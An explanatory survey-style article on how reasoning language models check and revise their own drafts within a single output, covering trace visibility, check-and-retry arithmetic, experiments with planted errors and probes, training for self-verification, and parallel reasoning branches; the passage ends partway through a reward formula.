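# Self-checking and revision within a single language model output, and how to read reasoning traces

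## How a model can draft, check and revise in one output

A large language model is a neural network that writes text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. A reasoning model is a language model whose training leads it to write out long working before it answers. This working often includes a first answer, a "wait", a recalculation and perhaps a second method. In self-checking and revision within a single output, the model tests or replaces something it wrote earlier, without a person or another program pointing out a mistake and without a second message asking it to look again.

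Since 2022 researchers have known that models answer many questions better when the prompt asks for intermediate steps. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), a paper on language models' frequent use of self-correction as a rhetorical figure, notes that the instruction "let's think step by step" can be enough. Developers then used reinforcement learning to make this way of working a trained habit. They let a model attempt problems with checkable answers and reward the attempts that end correctly, which strengthens whatever kind of working led there. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, brought such models to a wide public, and Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* highlighted its "reasoning tokens", which customers pay for but cannot see. DeepSeek-R1 followed in 2025 with traces that anyone could read and a much-quoted report of an "aha moment" during training. According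 to a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, the usual method is now supervised training on worked examples followed by reinforcement learning.

### Text that only grows

At each step the network takes the prompt and everything written so far as input, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again. For a prompt *x*, the probability of an output *y*₁, *y*₂, …, *y*ₜ is therefore a product:

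p(*y*₁ … *y*ₜ | *x*) = p(*y*₁ | *x*) × p(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × p(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

Each factor depends on all the earlier tokens and none of the later ones, and the product has no term for going back to change a token. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) describes a sampled token as "irrevocably appended" to the text, where it conditions every later choice. The paper presents this as the main structural weakness of autoregressive models, because an early mistake can spread through everything after it.

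A model cannot erase a mistake it has already written, but the mistake becomes part of the input for later tokens, and those tokens can begin a correction. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) tested this by planting errors in partly written solutions to mathematics problems and letting models continue. Every model tested sometimes recovered, including Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B, which are not reasoning models. All except DeepSeek-R1 still lost a meaningful amount of accuracy to the planted errors.

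A later token can be better than the one it corrects because the model can use intermediate results it has already written. The network runs through the same number of layers for every token, which limits the computation available for a multiplication done in one step. If the model first writes down two partial products, it can use them as input, and only an easy addition remains. Hu and colleagues cite work in which reasoning models appear to use about as many layers as their base models, which suggests that their gains come from longer text rather than deeper computation at each token.

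A rejected draft stays in the text and continues to bias the reasoning that follows, which *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) found by cutting failed attempts out of traces. Some other text generators can overwrite what they have written. LLaDA2.1, which Yao (2026) uses in *Self-Generated Error Training for Token Editing in Diffusion Language Models*, fills in a block of text over several rounds and can replace tokens from earlier rounds. The model in *Reviser* (2026) writes by moving a cursor and has a delete action.

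Append-only generation also gives researchers their main experimental tool. The network computes the next token from the text before it, regardless of who wrote that text. A researcher can therefore stop a model partway through, change a number in its working, delete a paragraph or insert a false statement, and let it continue. Most of what researchers know about self-checks comes from such experiments. They are somewhat artificial, since the model might hardly ever write the inserted sentence by itself.

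### What the model writes and what the user sees

The output of a reasoning model has two parts. The reasoning trace, or trace, is the text the model writes before its final answer, often between a pair of markers containing the word "think". The model then generates the final answer with the whole trace in its context. A trace summary is a shorter, rewritten version of the trace, which another model may write. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who build on the Claude models, a different model writes the summary, and the model doing the reasoning never receives it.

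People who use the leading commercial models see the final answer and may see a summary of the reasoning, but they do not see the trace. On current Claude models, the programming interface returns an empty summary field by default. Developers can request the summary, but no setting returns the trace. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning tokens and supplies a summary only on request, according to its *Reasoning models*, which covers GPT-5.5. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of human rights cases, did not assess the summaries of OpenAI's models because they were often empty and possibly unfaithful to the reasoning. Google offers optional "thought summaries" for its Gemini 2.5 and 3 models, according to its *Gemini thinking*. DeepSeek is the exception, since its V4 models return the trace itself in a field next to the answer, according to its *Thinking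 Mode*.

Companies may also drop the trace once the answer is complete. DeepSeek's V4 models, for example, don't carry the trace from one turn of a conversation into the next unless the model used a tool. A rejected draft therefore stays in the model's context until the output ends, but may be removed before the next turn.

Without the trace, a reader can miss much of a model's checking. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compares the responses of 15 models to 100 mathematics problems. GPT-5 labelled every sentence by its function, such as planning, calculating or verifying, and agreed with human labels for 86% of sentences in a hand-labelled sample. In seven reasoning models with open traces, verification took up between 9 and 12% of the tokens. DeepSeek-R1, for example, used about 940 of its 9,250 tokens per problem on it.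 In five models answering without a trace, the share was between 3 and 5%, and GPT-4o used 33 of its 690 tokens. OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini are reasoning models, but Li and colleagues could see only their final responses. Verification made up 4.3 and 4.7% of those, about the same as for GPT-4o, so anyone judging by the visible text would have concluded that these two models hardly checked their work.

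A summary of a trace may keep the main ideas but leave out a check that changed nothing, or present a corrected derivation as if it had contained no mistake. Readers can therefore learn very little about how often "wait" appeared in the trace by counting it in the summary. For this reason, most experiments on self-checking use open-weight models, which researchers can download and run themselves. It is still unclear how far the results apply to the strongest commercial systems.

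### A short trace and its parts

Suppose a user asks for the product of 17 and 24, and the model writes this invented trace:

> 17 × 24 = 398. Wait, 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, so 408.

The model then gives 408 as its final answer, which is correct. The number 398 is a *candidate answer*, an answer to the question that appears in the trace before the final answer. In a problem with a short answer like this one, the candidate is the draft. "Wait" is a *revision marker*, a word or phrase that signals that the model is reconsidering. The multiplication in two parts is a *self-check*, because it tests something the model wrote earlier in the same output. "So 408" is a *revision*, a new version of an earlier claim written after the old one, and 398 remains in the trace.

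*Backtracking* means abandoning a line of reasoning and resuming from an earlier point or with another method. The model does this on a small scale when it returns to the original product and splits 24 into 20 and 4. *Trials* are alternative attempts at the same problem, here the direct multiplication and the split one. *Reflection* is the part of a trace that follows the first candidate answer, which here is everything after 398.

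One stretch of text can fit several of these labels, but the labels do not always occur together. If the first line had read "17 × 24 = 408", the same words after "Wait" would have been a self-check without a revision. The text "398. Actually, 408" would be a revision without any visible check. A model that starts a long multiplication, leaves it unfinished and switches to the split has backtracked before producing any candidate answer.

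### Three questions about the same trace

All these terms describe text. Someone who asks whether the model "really" checked its multiplication usually wants to know more than that, and is likely to be asking several things at once:

1. Does the text contain a check?
2. Does the final answer depend on the check?
3. Did the model's internal state change when it wrote the check?

Reading the trace should answer the first question, and it does for 17 × 24, but longer traces are harder to read. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, altered single steps in the written reasoning of Gemma-2-9B-IT and let the model continue. In 15,336 of the continuations, the altered step did not lead the model to a wrong answer. Another language model judged whether Gemma had corrected the false step in writing or silently passed over it. Across four wordings of the judge's instructions, the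 share of silent cases ranged from 4% to 89%. A count of self-checks therefore means little without the definition used to count them.

To answer the second question, researchers use *rollouts*. A rollout is one sampled continuation of a given piece of text, and a batch of them gives an estimate of which answer the model was likely to reach from that point. In the multiplication example, researchers would cut the trace after 398, let the model continue a hundred times, and count how often it ends on 408. They would then repeat this with the trace cut after the check. If 95 of the 100 continuations in each batch reach 408, writing the check at that point made no difference to the answer.

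The third question is useful only if it is about a particular piece of information, such as which answer the model is heading for. A model's activations are the numbers its layers compute while processing text, and every new token brings new ones, so in a trivial sense the internal state always changes. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to read a particular piece of information from the activations, but this does not prove that the model uses it. *Steering* comes closer to testing that. The experimenter adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model is writing and observes whether a behaviour such as checking becomes stronger or weaker.

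A model can write out a self-check that has no effect on its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026), a study of small Qwen3 models, describes two almost identically worded checks from one solution to a geometry problem. In the first, the model raised a possible error in the setup, and in the second, a possible error in the coordinates of a point. Based on rollouts, the first check left the probability of the eventual answer unchanged, while the second uncovered a wrong sign and raised that probability from about 52% to about 94%. Checking may still have been useful in the first case, because rollouts that start before a check may contain a similar one a few lines later. The unchanged probability would then mean only that this particular check was replaceable.

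A model can also write a check while its apparent answer stays the same. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict which of four options DeepSeek-R1 would choose on multiple-choice questions. In 215 of 522 traces, the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. Those traces still contained passages of reconsideration, at a rate of 1.5 per hundred steps compared with 3.3 in the others. Boppana and colleagues take the lower rate as a sign that such passages are mostly genuine. But the passages still appeared almost half as often in the high-confidence traces, and a reader with only the text could not tell which kind of trace a given "wait" came from.

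A model can also correct an error without any check appearing in the trace. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted an arithmetic error such as 3 + 4 = 6 at the beginning of a trace. In 55 to 78% of cases on grade-school problems, three models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, carried the error through to a wrong conclusion in the trace but then gave the right final answer. They corrected the error in writing in fewer than 6% of cases. The pattern persisted when the question was hidden at the final-answer stage, which suggests that the models were not simply solving the problem again. Probes could also distinguish the activations behind these recovered answers from those behind ordinary correct ones almost perfectly. These measurements were taken at the final answer, so they do not show whether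 the error was detected earlier, during the trace. Without inserted errors, the models gave a right answer after a wrong trace in at most 1.9% of cases.

That last figure suggests another possible case, in which the final answer depends on the written check even though the internal reading doesn't change. Suppose a probe reads 408 from the activations while the model writes 398. If the trace stopped there, the model would most likely copy 398 into its final answer, because final answers nearly always agree with the trace. A written check that corrected 398 to 408 would then determine the answer, although the probe would show 408 both before and after the check.

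## When checking its own draft helps a model

Checking a draft can lead a model to correct a wrong answer or to discard a right one. Whether it raises accuracy depends on how often the model accepts wrong drafts, how often it rejects right ones, and how good its next attempt is after a rejection.

### The arithmetic of check and retry

Suppose a model writes a draft that is correct with probability μ and then checks it. The check rejects a correct draft with probability *a* and accepts an incorrect one with probability *b*. The model keeps writing new drafts until one passes the check, and each new draft is correct with probability μ, regardless of what the earlier drafts contained.

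In each round the model accepts a right draft with probability μ(1 − *a*) and a wrong one with probability (1 − μ)*b*. Otherwise it starts again under the same conditions. The probability that the accepted answer is right is therefore

P(right) = μ(1 − *a*) / [μ(1 − *a*) + (1 − μ)*b*]

If μ = 0.6, *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.3, then of 100 drafts, 60 are right and 54 of those pass the check, while 40 are wrong and 12 of those pass. So 54 of the 66 accepted answers are right, or about 82%. To get this gain, the model writes about one and a half drafts per accepted answer. If the check instead accepts nearly everything, with *b* = 0.9, then 36 of the 40 wrong drafts pass. Now 54 of the 90 accepted answers are right, and accuracy is 60%, the same as with no check.

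Checking raises accuracy above μ exactly when *a* + *b* is below 1, meaning that right drafts pass more often than wrong ones. Even a poor check can meet this condition: one that rejects 60% of right drafts and accepts 20% of wrong ones would raise accuracy from 60% to 75%, although the model would need about three drafts per answer.

Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, proved the same condition for problems that take several steps. They write *e*₋ for the rate of wrong rejections (*a* above), *e*₊ for the rate of wrong acceptances (*b* above), and μ for the probability that a single step is right. The model checks each step and redoes it after a rejection, so the accuracy on a problem with *n* steps is the fraction above raised to the power *n*. If each of ten steps is right with probability 0.95, the whole solution is right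 about 60% of the time. Checking every step with *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.3 raises that to about 84%.

Yu and colleagues then trained very small transformers, with 1, 4 and 16 million parameters, to multiply integers and solve Sudoku puzzles. The models write each step followed by a verdict on it, without using natural language, and the software discards any step with a negative verdict. On the harder problems of the kind used in training, such as products of numbers with six to eight digits, checking helped the two larger sizes of model but not the smallest. One of the smallest multiplication models did badly because it rejected too many correct steps.

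Wrong rejections lower accuracy even with unlimited attempts, because each one replaces a correct draft with a new draft that may be wrong and still pass. Each one also uses up steps, which are limited in practice (to 64 in these experiments). Yu and colleagues conclude that a high *a* is worse than a high *b* when the step limit is tight.

Whether checking helps also depends on the type of problem. A wrong Sudoku board often visibly breaks a rule, for example by having two sevens in one row, but a model can detect a wrong running total in a multiplication only by recalculating it. When Yu and colleagues also let their models return to earlier steps after repeated rejections, performance improved further in Sudoku but not in multiplication.

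### When the retry is worse than the first draft

The formula assumes that a retry is as likely to be right as a first draft. Suppose a retry written with the rejected draft in view is right only 30% of the time, and the check works as before. Of 100 first drafts, 54 are right and pass, 12 are wrong and pass, and the model rejects 34. Each retry has a 27% chance of being right and passing, and a 21% chance of being wrong and passing. If the model retries until an answer passes, about 56% of the answers that replace the 34 rejected drafts are right. That adds 19 right answers to the 54, so accuracy is about 73% instead of 82%.

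A stronger model can even lose accuracy with the same check and retries. If 95 of 100 first drafts are right, the check rejects 9.5 right drafts and only 3.5 wrong ones. Replacing these 13 drafts with retries that are right 56% of the time lowers accuracy to about 93%. Independent retries would raise it to 98%.

Yu and colleagues cover this case too. If attempts get worse, their proof guarantees a gain only when

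*a* / [*k*(1 − μ)] + *b* < 1

Here *a* and μ are the values for the first attempt, and *b* is the highest rate of wrong acceptance on any attempt. *k* measures how quickly attempts get worse. It is the lowest ratio of the chance of producing and accepting a right answer on one attempt to the same chance on the previous attempt. In the example with μ = 0.6, *k* is 0.5 and the left side is 0.8, so the guarantee holds. As μ approaches 1, the left side grows without limit, so a model with better first drafts needs a check that rejects fewer of them by mistake.

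Retries can be worse than first drafts for at least two reasons. One is that rejected drafts come disproportionately from hard problems. A model that always solves 60 of 100 problems and never solves the other 40 has an average accuracy of 60%, but retries will never raise it, even if each one starts from scratch. Yu and colleagues give this reason for considering worsening attempts, since their models never see the rejected steps.

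The other reason is the shared context. The rejected draft stays in the trace and can steer the next attempt back to the same mistake. The shared context can also affect the check. If a model misreads the question while drafting and relies on the same misreading while checking, the wrong draft passes, so *b* is close to 1 for those mistakes. Hiding the draft may reduce these effects, but it does not make a hard problem easier.

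### Hiding the draft from the next attempt

Researchers tried separating the check from the draft before reasoning models existed. Chain-of-Verification, a prompting method from 2023, has a model write questions that test its draft and then answer them. Its developers compared answers written with and without the draft in view, because a model that can see its draft may simply repeat it.

In *AhaPro*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran a more recent test with 400 rebus puzzles, in which the arrangement of letters and pictures stands for a word or phrase. For example, the letters M and A inside a large E stand for "Maine" (M-A-in-E). These puzzles are useful for studying revision because the first reading is often wrong and the solver has to reinterpret the clues.

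Guo and colleagues found that eleven models often noticed a problem without effectively revising their reasoning. When a model explicitly noted a conflict, such as a clue that did not fit its candidate answer, no effective revision followed in 33 to 67% of traces, depending on the model. Models also dropped between 8 and 60% of the better interpretations they had found. These figures are approximate because language models did much of the labelling.

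To test the effect of the earlier reasoning, Guo and colleagues stopped Qwen 3.7 Plus and Qwen 3.8 Max after the model had a preferred answer and had noticed a conflict, but before it had repaired anything. The model then continued either from its full reasoning or from only the puzzle, the task and a standardised note on the evidence and the conflict. The researchers did this for traces where the preferred answer was wrong and, as a control, for traces where it was right.

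| Model | Earlier reasoning | Kept the wrong answer | Repaired the wrong answer | Lost a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | kept | 34 of 60 | 6 of 60 | 1 of 22 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | removed | 15 of 60 | 11 of 60 | 4 of 22 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | kept | 21 of 44 | 5 of 44 | 4 of 31 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | removed | 4 of 44 | 7 of 44 | 9 of 31 |

Removing the reasoning made both models far less likely to keep a wrong answer, but they usually replaced it with another wrong one. The increase in corrected answers was small enough to be due to chance, and both models changed more of their right answers to wrong ones.

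The results suggest that shared context and problem difficulty both matter. Seeing their old reasoning clearly made the models more likely to keep their first answer. But without it they still solved only 16 to 18% of the puzzles they had got wrong, compared with 36 and 57% of the full set, so those puzzles were probably harder than average.

Guo and colleagues also let each model make three independent attempts from the same point and then choose among the results. Without the earlier reasoning, Qwen 3.7 Plus produced the right answer at least once for 16 of the 60 puzzles, compared with 8 when the reasoning was included. It chose the right answer in only 10 of those 16 cases, so this method did no better than a single fresh attempt, which repaired 11. Qwen 3.8 Max produced the right answer for 9 of its 44 puzzles with or without the earlier reasoning, and chose it every time.

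The models probably made some of their mistakes because they misread the pictures. When Guo and colleagues added written descriptions of 100 of the pictures, accuracy rose from 47% to 61% for Qwen 3.7 Plus, from 63% to 73% for Qwen 3.8 Max and from 39% to 55% for Claude Opus 4.8. A model that misreads a picture can rely on the same misreading when it checks its answer, and so miss the mistake.

In mathematics and science problems, it matters whether the model removes the original error before trying again. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested eight models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-OSS families, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*. In their method, Thought-ICS, the model writes its solution one numbered step at a time. If an outside grader marks the final answer wrong, the model identifies the first faulty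 step. The software then deletes that step and everything after it, and the model continues from what remains.

If the model names a step after the real error, the error stays in the text. Retries succeeded two to four times as often from text without the error as from text that still contained it. Part of this gap may again come from differences between the problems, since a model may find errors more easily in problems it can also solve. Samanta and colleagues located the true first error by asking three other language models, which all agreed in only 51% of cases, so the sorting of retries into these two groups is also imprecise.

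Writing in separate steps helped the models find the error. They cut the text early enough to remove it in roughly 60 to 80% of cases, compared with 30 to 45% when they had written ordinary continuous reasoning. In continuous reasoning, they tended to identify a later passage as the source of the mistake. A model that revises within a normal trace may well do the same and fix a consequence of the error but not its cause.

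Deleting a failed attempt also deletes the information that it failed. Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Fail, Recover*, trained Qwen3-4B to solve small Sudoku puzzles with a special backtracking action. When the model uses it, the software deletes the failed branch. In one version, nothing replaces the branch, and the model may try it again. In another, the software inserts a short summary of the branch and why it failed. Models with the summary solved notably more puzzles.

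That result favours summarising a failed attempt over keeping it in full or forgetting it. But the reason for failure in the summary came from a program that checks Sudoku rules exactly. A model that summarises its own failures might write down a wrong reason, and the summary could mislead it as much as the old draft.

### Asking a model to review its answer

Before reasoning models, researchers usually studied self-correction in three turns. The model answered a question, a second message asked it to criticise the answer, and a third asked for an improved version. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2024) found that this often made answers worse. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* notes that this result applies when the request for criticism contains no helpful information about the problem.

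The arithmetic helps explain this. Asking the model to review an answer adds no evidence about whether the answer is right, but it may well make the model more inclined to find fault, which raises *a*. If the model already answers most questions correctly, most of the drafts it rejects can be right. The model then writes the replacement with the old answer and a possibly mistaken criticism in its context.

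Samanta and colleagues measured these quantities when they removed the outside grader and let the models judge their own answers. The models flagged 68% of wrong answers and left 67% of right answers alone, so *a* was about 0.33 and *b* about 0.32. The procedure turned 10.9% of right answers wrong and fixed only 6.2% of wrong ones, rates that would lower a model from 60% to about 56%. The sum of *a* and *b* is well below 1, and with independent retries such a check would raise the same model to about 76%.

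The comparison is rough because the error rates are averages over several rounds of checking, and the models got worse at recognising right answers over those rounds. Still, a check that did better than chance led to a loss. The models flagged about two-thirds of wrong answers but corrected very few of them, so much of the problem was in the retries.

Having the models judge each answer several times didn't solve the problem, because stricter rules for triggering a retry spoiled fewer right answers but also fixed fewer wrong ones. Samanta and colleagues collected nine verdicts per answer and tried different rules for combining them. When a single negative verdict was enough to trigger a retry, the procedure spoiled 21.4% of right answers and fixed 8.1% of wrong ones. When all nine verdicts had to be negative, it spoiled 6.0% and fixed 3.5%.

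The procedure did improve accuracy overall when Samanta and colleagues kept the first answer unless the model had accepted a replacement. Without this rule, the procedure spoiled 51% of right answers in cases where the model judged its answer wrong but could not find a faulty step, and 77% in cases where it reached the limit on attempts without accepting anything. When the model accepted a final version, the procedure spoiled only 2.5% of right answers and fixed 6.4% of wrong ones. With the rule, it beat Chain-of-Verification and another prompting method, Self-Refine, on every model except the 3-billion-parameter Llama. A model's rejection of its draft is weak evidence that the draft is wrong, but it is stronger evidence when the model can also point to the mistake and produce a version that passes.

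Unlike these procedures, revision within one output lets the model correct a step before it reaches an answer. The single-utterance study planted errors in the first 100 tokens of a solution and found that models differed widely in how well they recovered. On 500 competition problems, DeepSeek-R1 solved 91.9% normally and 90.0% after a planted error in its own working. Accuracy fell from 85.1% to 54.0% for Qwen 2.5 72B and from 75.0% to 52.2% for Llama 3.3 70B. On grade-school problems, the accuracy of the small model Command R7B fell from 88.0% to 10.8%.

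QwQ 32B Preview, an early reasoning model, recovered well from planted errors only when they were in its own working. In that case it reached 66.4% on the grade-school problems, compared with 24.0% when another model had written the opening. It often failed to start its usual self-questioning after an opening in a different style. Its ability to correct errors seems to have depended partly on writing in its usual style, whereas DeepSeek-R1 could return to its own style after almost any opening.

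These rates may overstate how often models recover from their own mistakes. Another model planted the errors, for example by moving a decimal point or swapping multiplication for division, and such changes can stand out. When a model makes a mistake itself, whatever led it to write the mistake may also lead it to accept the mistake when it checks. Tsui (2025) also found that models miss errors in their own output.

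### Training a model to check

Newer work trains models to check their own answers instead of only asking them to. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. One version of each model was rewarded for solving mathematics problems. The other was rewarded only for correctly judging whether its own solutions were right, and each batch contained equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.

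Chen and colleagues then tested both versions on six sets of mathematics problems and also asked them to judge solutions written by a different model.

| Model size | Rewarded for | Problems solved | Tokens per problem | Solutions judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | solving | 20.2% | 1,604 | 46.0% |
| 1.5 billion | judging | 21.7% | 1,227 | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | solving | 28.5% | 3,273 | 55.2% |
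| 3 billion | judging | 29.5% | 1,936 | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | solving | 38.9% | 4,458 | 68.8% |
| 7 billion | judging | 38.4% | 1,152 | 69.5% |

Models trained only to judge solved about as many problems as models trained to solve, and they wrote less. Training to solve transferred less well to judging. It had almost no effect on the smallest model's judgement and made the 3-billion-parameter model a worse judge. Chen and colleagues describe this as a lasting asymmetry between the two skills, but at 7 billion parameters the two versions judged almost equally well. Despite the similar averages for solving, models trained to judge did worse on difficult problems. On the 2025 edition of AIME, a hard mathematics competition, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 18.1% after training to solve and 11.7% after training to judge.

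Chen and colleagues attribute the shorter traces to better-timed checks, which the model makes when something is likely to be wrong and skips otherwise. In an experiment that supports this, they gave the models partial solutions with planted mistakes for 1,545 problems, and the version trained to judge reached the right answer more often than the version trained to solve. But judging a solution often involves working through the problem again, so the training may also have been practice in solving.

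Learning to check steps may also improve a model's first drafts. When Yu and colleagues trained small transformers to label steps as right or wrong, the two smaller sizes got better at multiplication, even with the checks switched off during the test. In the formula, training to check can raise μ as well as lower *a* and *b*.

In Chen and colleagues' study, alternating between training to solve and training to judge worked best for the smallest and largest models. Compared with training only to solve, it raised the average from 20.2 to 22.7% for the smallest model and from 38.9 to 40.3% for the largest. The middle model's average rose from 28.5 to 29.4%, about the same as with training only to judge.

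A model also has to learn what to do after it rejects a draft, which stays in its context. *ReVISE* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3 models with 1 and 8 billion parameters to do this. After each draft, the model chooses between a token that ends the output and a special token that starts a revision. In the first stage of training, the model learns to prefer ending after a right draft and revising after a wrong one. In the second, it is trained on its own wrong drafts, each followed by the revision token and a correct reference solution, and learns to prefer that continuation to ending the output.

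The second stage deals with shared context by training the model to write a right solution after a wrong one. The gains were modest. The small model solved 28.1% of grade-school problems, compared with 26.2% for the best alternative training method. The larger model solved 33.6% of competition problems, compared with 30.8%.

The probability that a ReVISE model assigns to ending its output after a draft also serves as a measure of confidence. Lee and colleagues generated several answers to each question and weighted each answer's vote by this probability. With five answers, the larger model scored 37.6% on the competition problems, compared with 35.6% for the best alternative with ordinary majority voting. A check can therefore help in choosing between finished answers, even without any revision.

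Reinforcement learning that rewards only right final answers does not grade the model's checks. Such training made Yu and colleagues' multiplication models, with 4 and 16 million parameters, reject fewer right steps but also accept more wrong ones. Accuracy rose on problems like those in training and hardly changed on longer ones. Yu and colleagues attribute the greater leniency to the limited number of attempts allowed during training. A wrong rejection uses up attempts and can make the model miss its reward, and becoming more lenient is easier to learn than becoming better at telling right steps from wrong ones.

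Reinforcement learning also made the 4-million-parameter model check much more often when checks were optional, especially on hard problems. This happened only when sampling during training was random enough for a retry to find something new. With less random sampling, checks stayed rare. These models are tiny and don't use language, and DeepSeek-R1's recovery from planted errors suggests that large-scale training can produce much better correction. But the experiments show that a model can learn to check more often while its checks miss more mistakes.

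## Trying several approaches in one trace

When a model tries several approaches to a problem in an ordinary trace, it writes them one after another. They are parallel only in the logical sense that none needs the result of another, so different people could work on them in separate rooms. Each later attempt still has the earlier ones in its context, so a failed attempt can influence the next. (A model may also hold several candidate answers in its activations without writing any of them.)

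### Subtasks and trials

*Parason* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) divides the parallel work in a trace into subtasks and trials. A model needs the results of all its subtasks. In a geometry problem, for example, it may need two distances for one formula, and it can calculate them in either order. Trials are alternatives, so one success is enough.

Their main example is a trace in which DeepSeek-R1 has to make 24 from the numbers 6, 9, 9 and 10 with basic arithmetic. The model notices that 4 × 6 = 24 and looks for a way to make 4 from 9, 9 and 10, without success. It then tries other combinations:

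- 10 × (9 − 6) − 9 = 21
- 9 × (10 − 6) − 9 = 27
- (9 + 9) × (10 − 6) = 72
- (9 + 9 − 10) × 6 = 48

Next it tries dividing 9 × 10 = 90 by 4 and gets 22.5. A few lines later it tries 90 / 6 = 15, adds the remaining 9 and gets 24. It checks the order of operations, tries a few more combinations such as 9 + 9 + 10 − 6 = 22, and then gives the solution it had already found.

All these combinations are trials. The model could have tried 90 / 6 + 9 first, without first finding that another combination makes 21. But the successful trial seems to have come from a failed one, since it starts from the 90 that the model had just been trying to divide. Someone given only the other trials might not have thought of it.

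Zhang and colleagues also show this reasoning rewritten as a plan with three subtasks, each containing its own trials: make 4 to go with the 6, divide 9 × 10, and look for simpler alternatives. By their own definition, the subtasks look more like trials, because the second is enough to solve the puzzle. The plan also benefits from hindsight, since it includes dividing 9 × 10 from the start, whereas DeepSeek-R1 reached that idea only after several failures.

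### How common trials are

Zhang and colleagues counted subtasks and trials in the reasoning of nine models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields, and OpenMathReasoning, a set of mathematics problems that are mostly easier. The table gives the share of trials for six of the models.

| Model | Text labelled | Humanity's Last Exam | OpenMathReasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
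| DeepSeek-R1 | trace | 73.8% | 68.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | trace | 65.5% | 58.1% |
| Kimi 2.6 | trace | 57.9% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | summary | 76.1% | 65.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | summary | 70.1% | 55.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | summary | 53.1% | 42.6% |

All nine models had a higher share of trials on Humanity's Last Exam, although the difference was tiny for Kimi 2.6. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models rely more on trials when problems are hard. That is plausible, but the two sets also differ in subject.

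The percentages depend heavily on the labelling. For the first 100 problems in each set, a language model grouped the paragraphs of every trace into steps. It was instructed that paragraphs starting with "Alternatively", "Wait" or "But" were likely to begin a new step. It then labelled steps as trials if they introduced an idea that might not work, and as subtasks if they belonged to a known path to the solution.

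The 65.5% for DeepSeek-V4 is closer to the share of steps in which the model tried something uncertain than to the share of work that software could run in parallel, though Zhang and colleagues describe the results as shares of "parallelizable" reasoning. Every step received one of the two labels, and the instructions didn't ask whether the step could be done independently of the others. A routine calculation that depends on the line before it would therefore count as a subtask.

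For the closed models, the labels apply to summaries of the traces, so the low figures for Gemini 3 Pro may be due as much to how Google summarises traces as to how the model reasons.

### Running branches at the same time

If trials don't need each other's results, software can generate them simultaneously as separate branches. The time doesn't grow in proportion to the number of branches, because a graphics processor can fetch the model's weights from memory once and use them for several branches. According to *ParaThinker* (2025), generating 16 branches takes less than twice as long as generating one branch of the same length.

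The model first has to mark where each path begins and ends. In *Parallel-R1*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small pretrained model, to do this with tags. When the model reaches a difficult point, it writes a tag that opens a parallel block. It then writes several paths, each between its own pair of tags, and a summary that combines them before continuing its main line of reasoning.

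This format doesn't appear in pretraining data, so the training starts with examples. A larger model could write valid examples for 83.7% of grade-school problems but none of the harder competition problems, so Zheng and colleagues taught the format using only grade-school problems. They then used reinforcement learning on the same problems, rewarding an output only if it was correct and contained a parallel block. In the last stage, they switched to harder problems and rewarded any correct answer, with or without a parallel block. The final model averaged 48.9% on four sets of mathematics problems, compared with 45.1% for a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

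In that version, the model can still use earlier paths when it writes later ones, as in an ordinary trace. Zheng and colleagues built another version in which the model, when writing a path, can use only that path and the text before the block. It averaged about 47%, so isolating the paths brought no gain, although the two versions were also trained differently.

During training, the parallel blocks moved towards the end of the output. Zheng and colleagues interpret this to mean that the model used several paths to look for a solution early in training, and later used them to check an answer it had already found in a single line of reasoning.

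Marked branches can also repeat the same idea. In *Parallel Thinking for Large Language Model with Path Diversity*, Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026) reproduced Parallel-R1 and had GPT-5-mini rate the similarity of 1,156 pairs of paths. It rated 62% of the pairs at 0.9 or higher. In one pair, both paths used the same observation, worded differently, to reach a probability of 1/8.

Qian and colleagues blame the reward, which depends only on the final answer. All paths come from the same network, so training strengthens whichever approach works most reliably in every path at once. They added a reward for paths that begin with different words, which improved accuracy. As they acknowledge, this is a crude measure of variety, because two paths can begin differently and still use the same method.

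Parason uses a stricter format. Each parallel region starts with an outline that lists the branches and labels each as a subtask or a trial. One or more threads follow, and a thread can contain another parallel region. A formal grammar fixes the order of the tags, so software can read the outline, send each branch to a separate worker and return the results to the main trace. The training data came from 964 traces generated by Qwen3-8B and labeled by Gemini 3 Flash.

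In the reinforcement learning that follows, a wrong answer earns −1. The reward for a right answer is

reward = 1 + 2 × (−α*L* + β₁*S* + β₂*T* + *A*)

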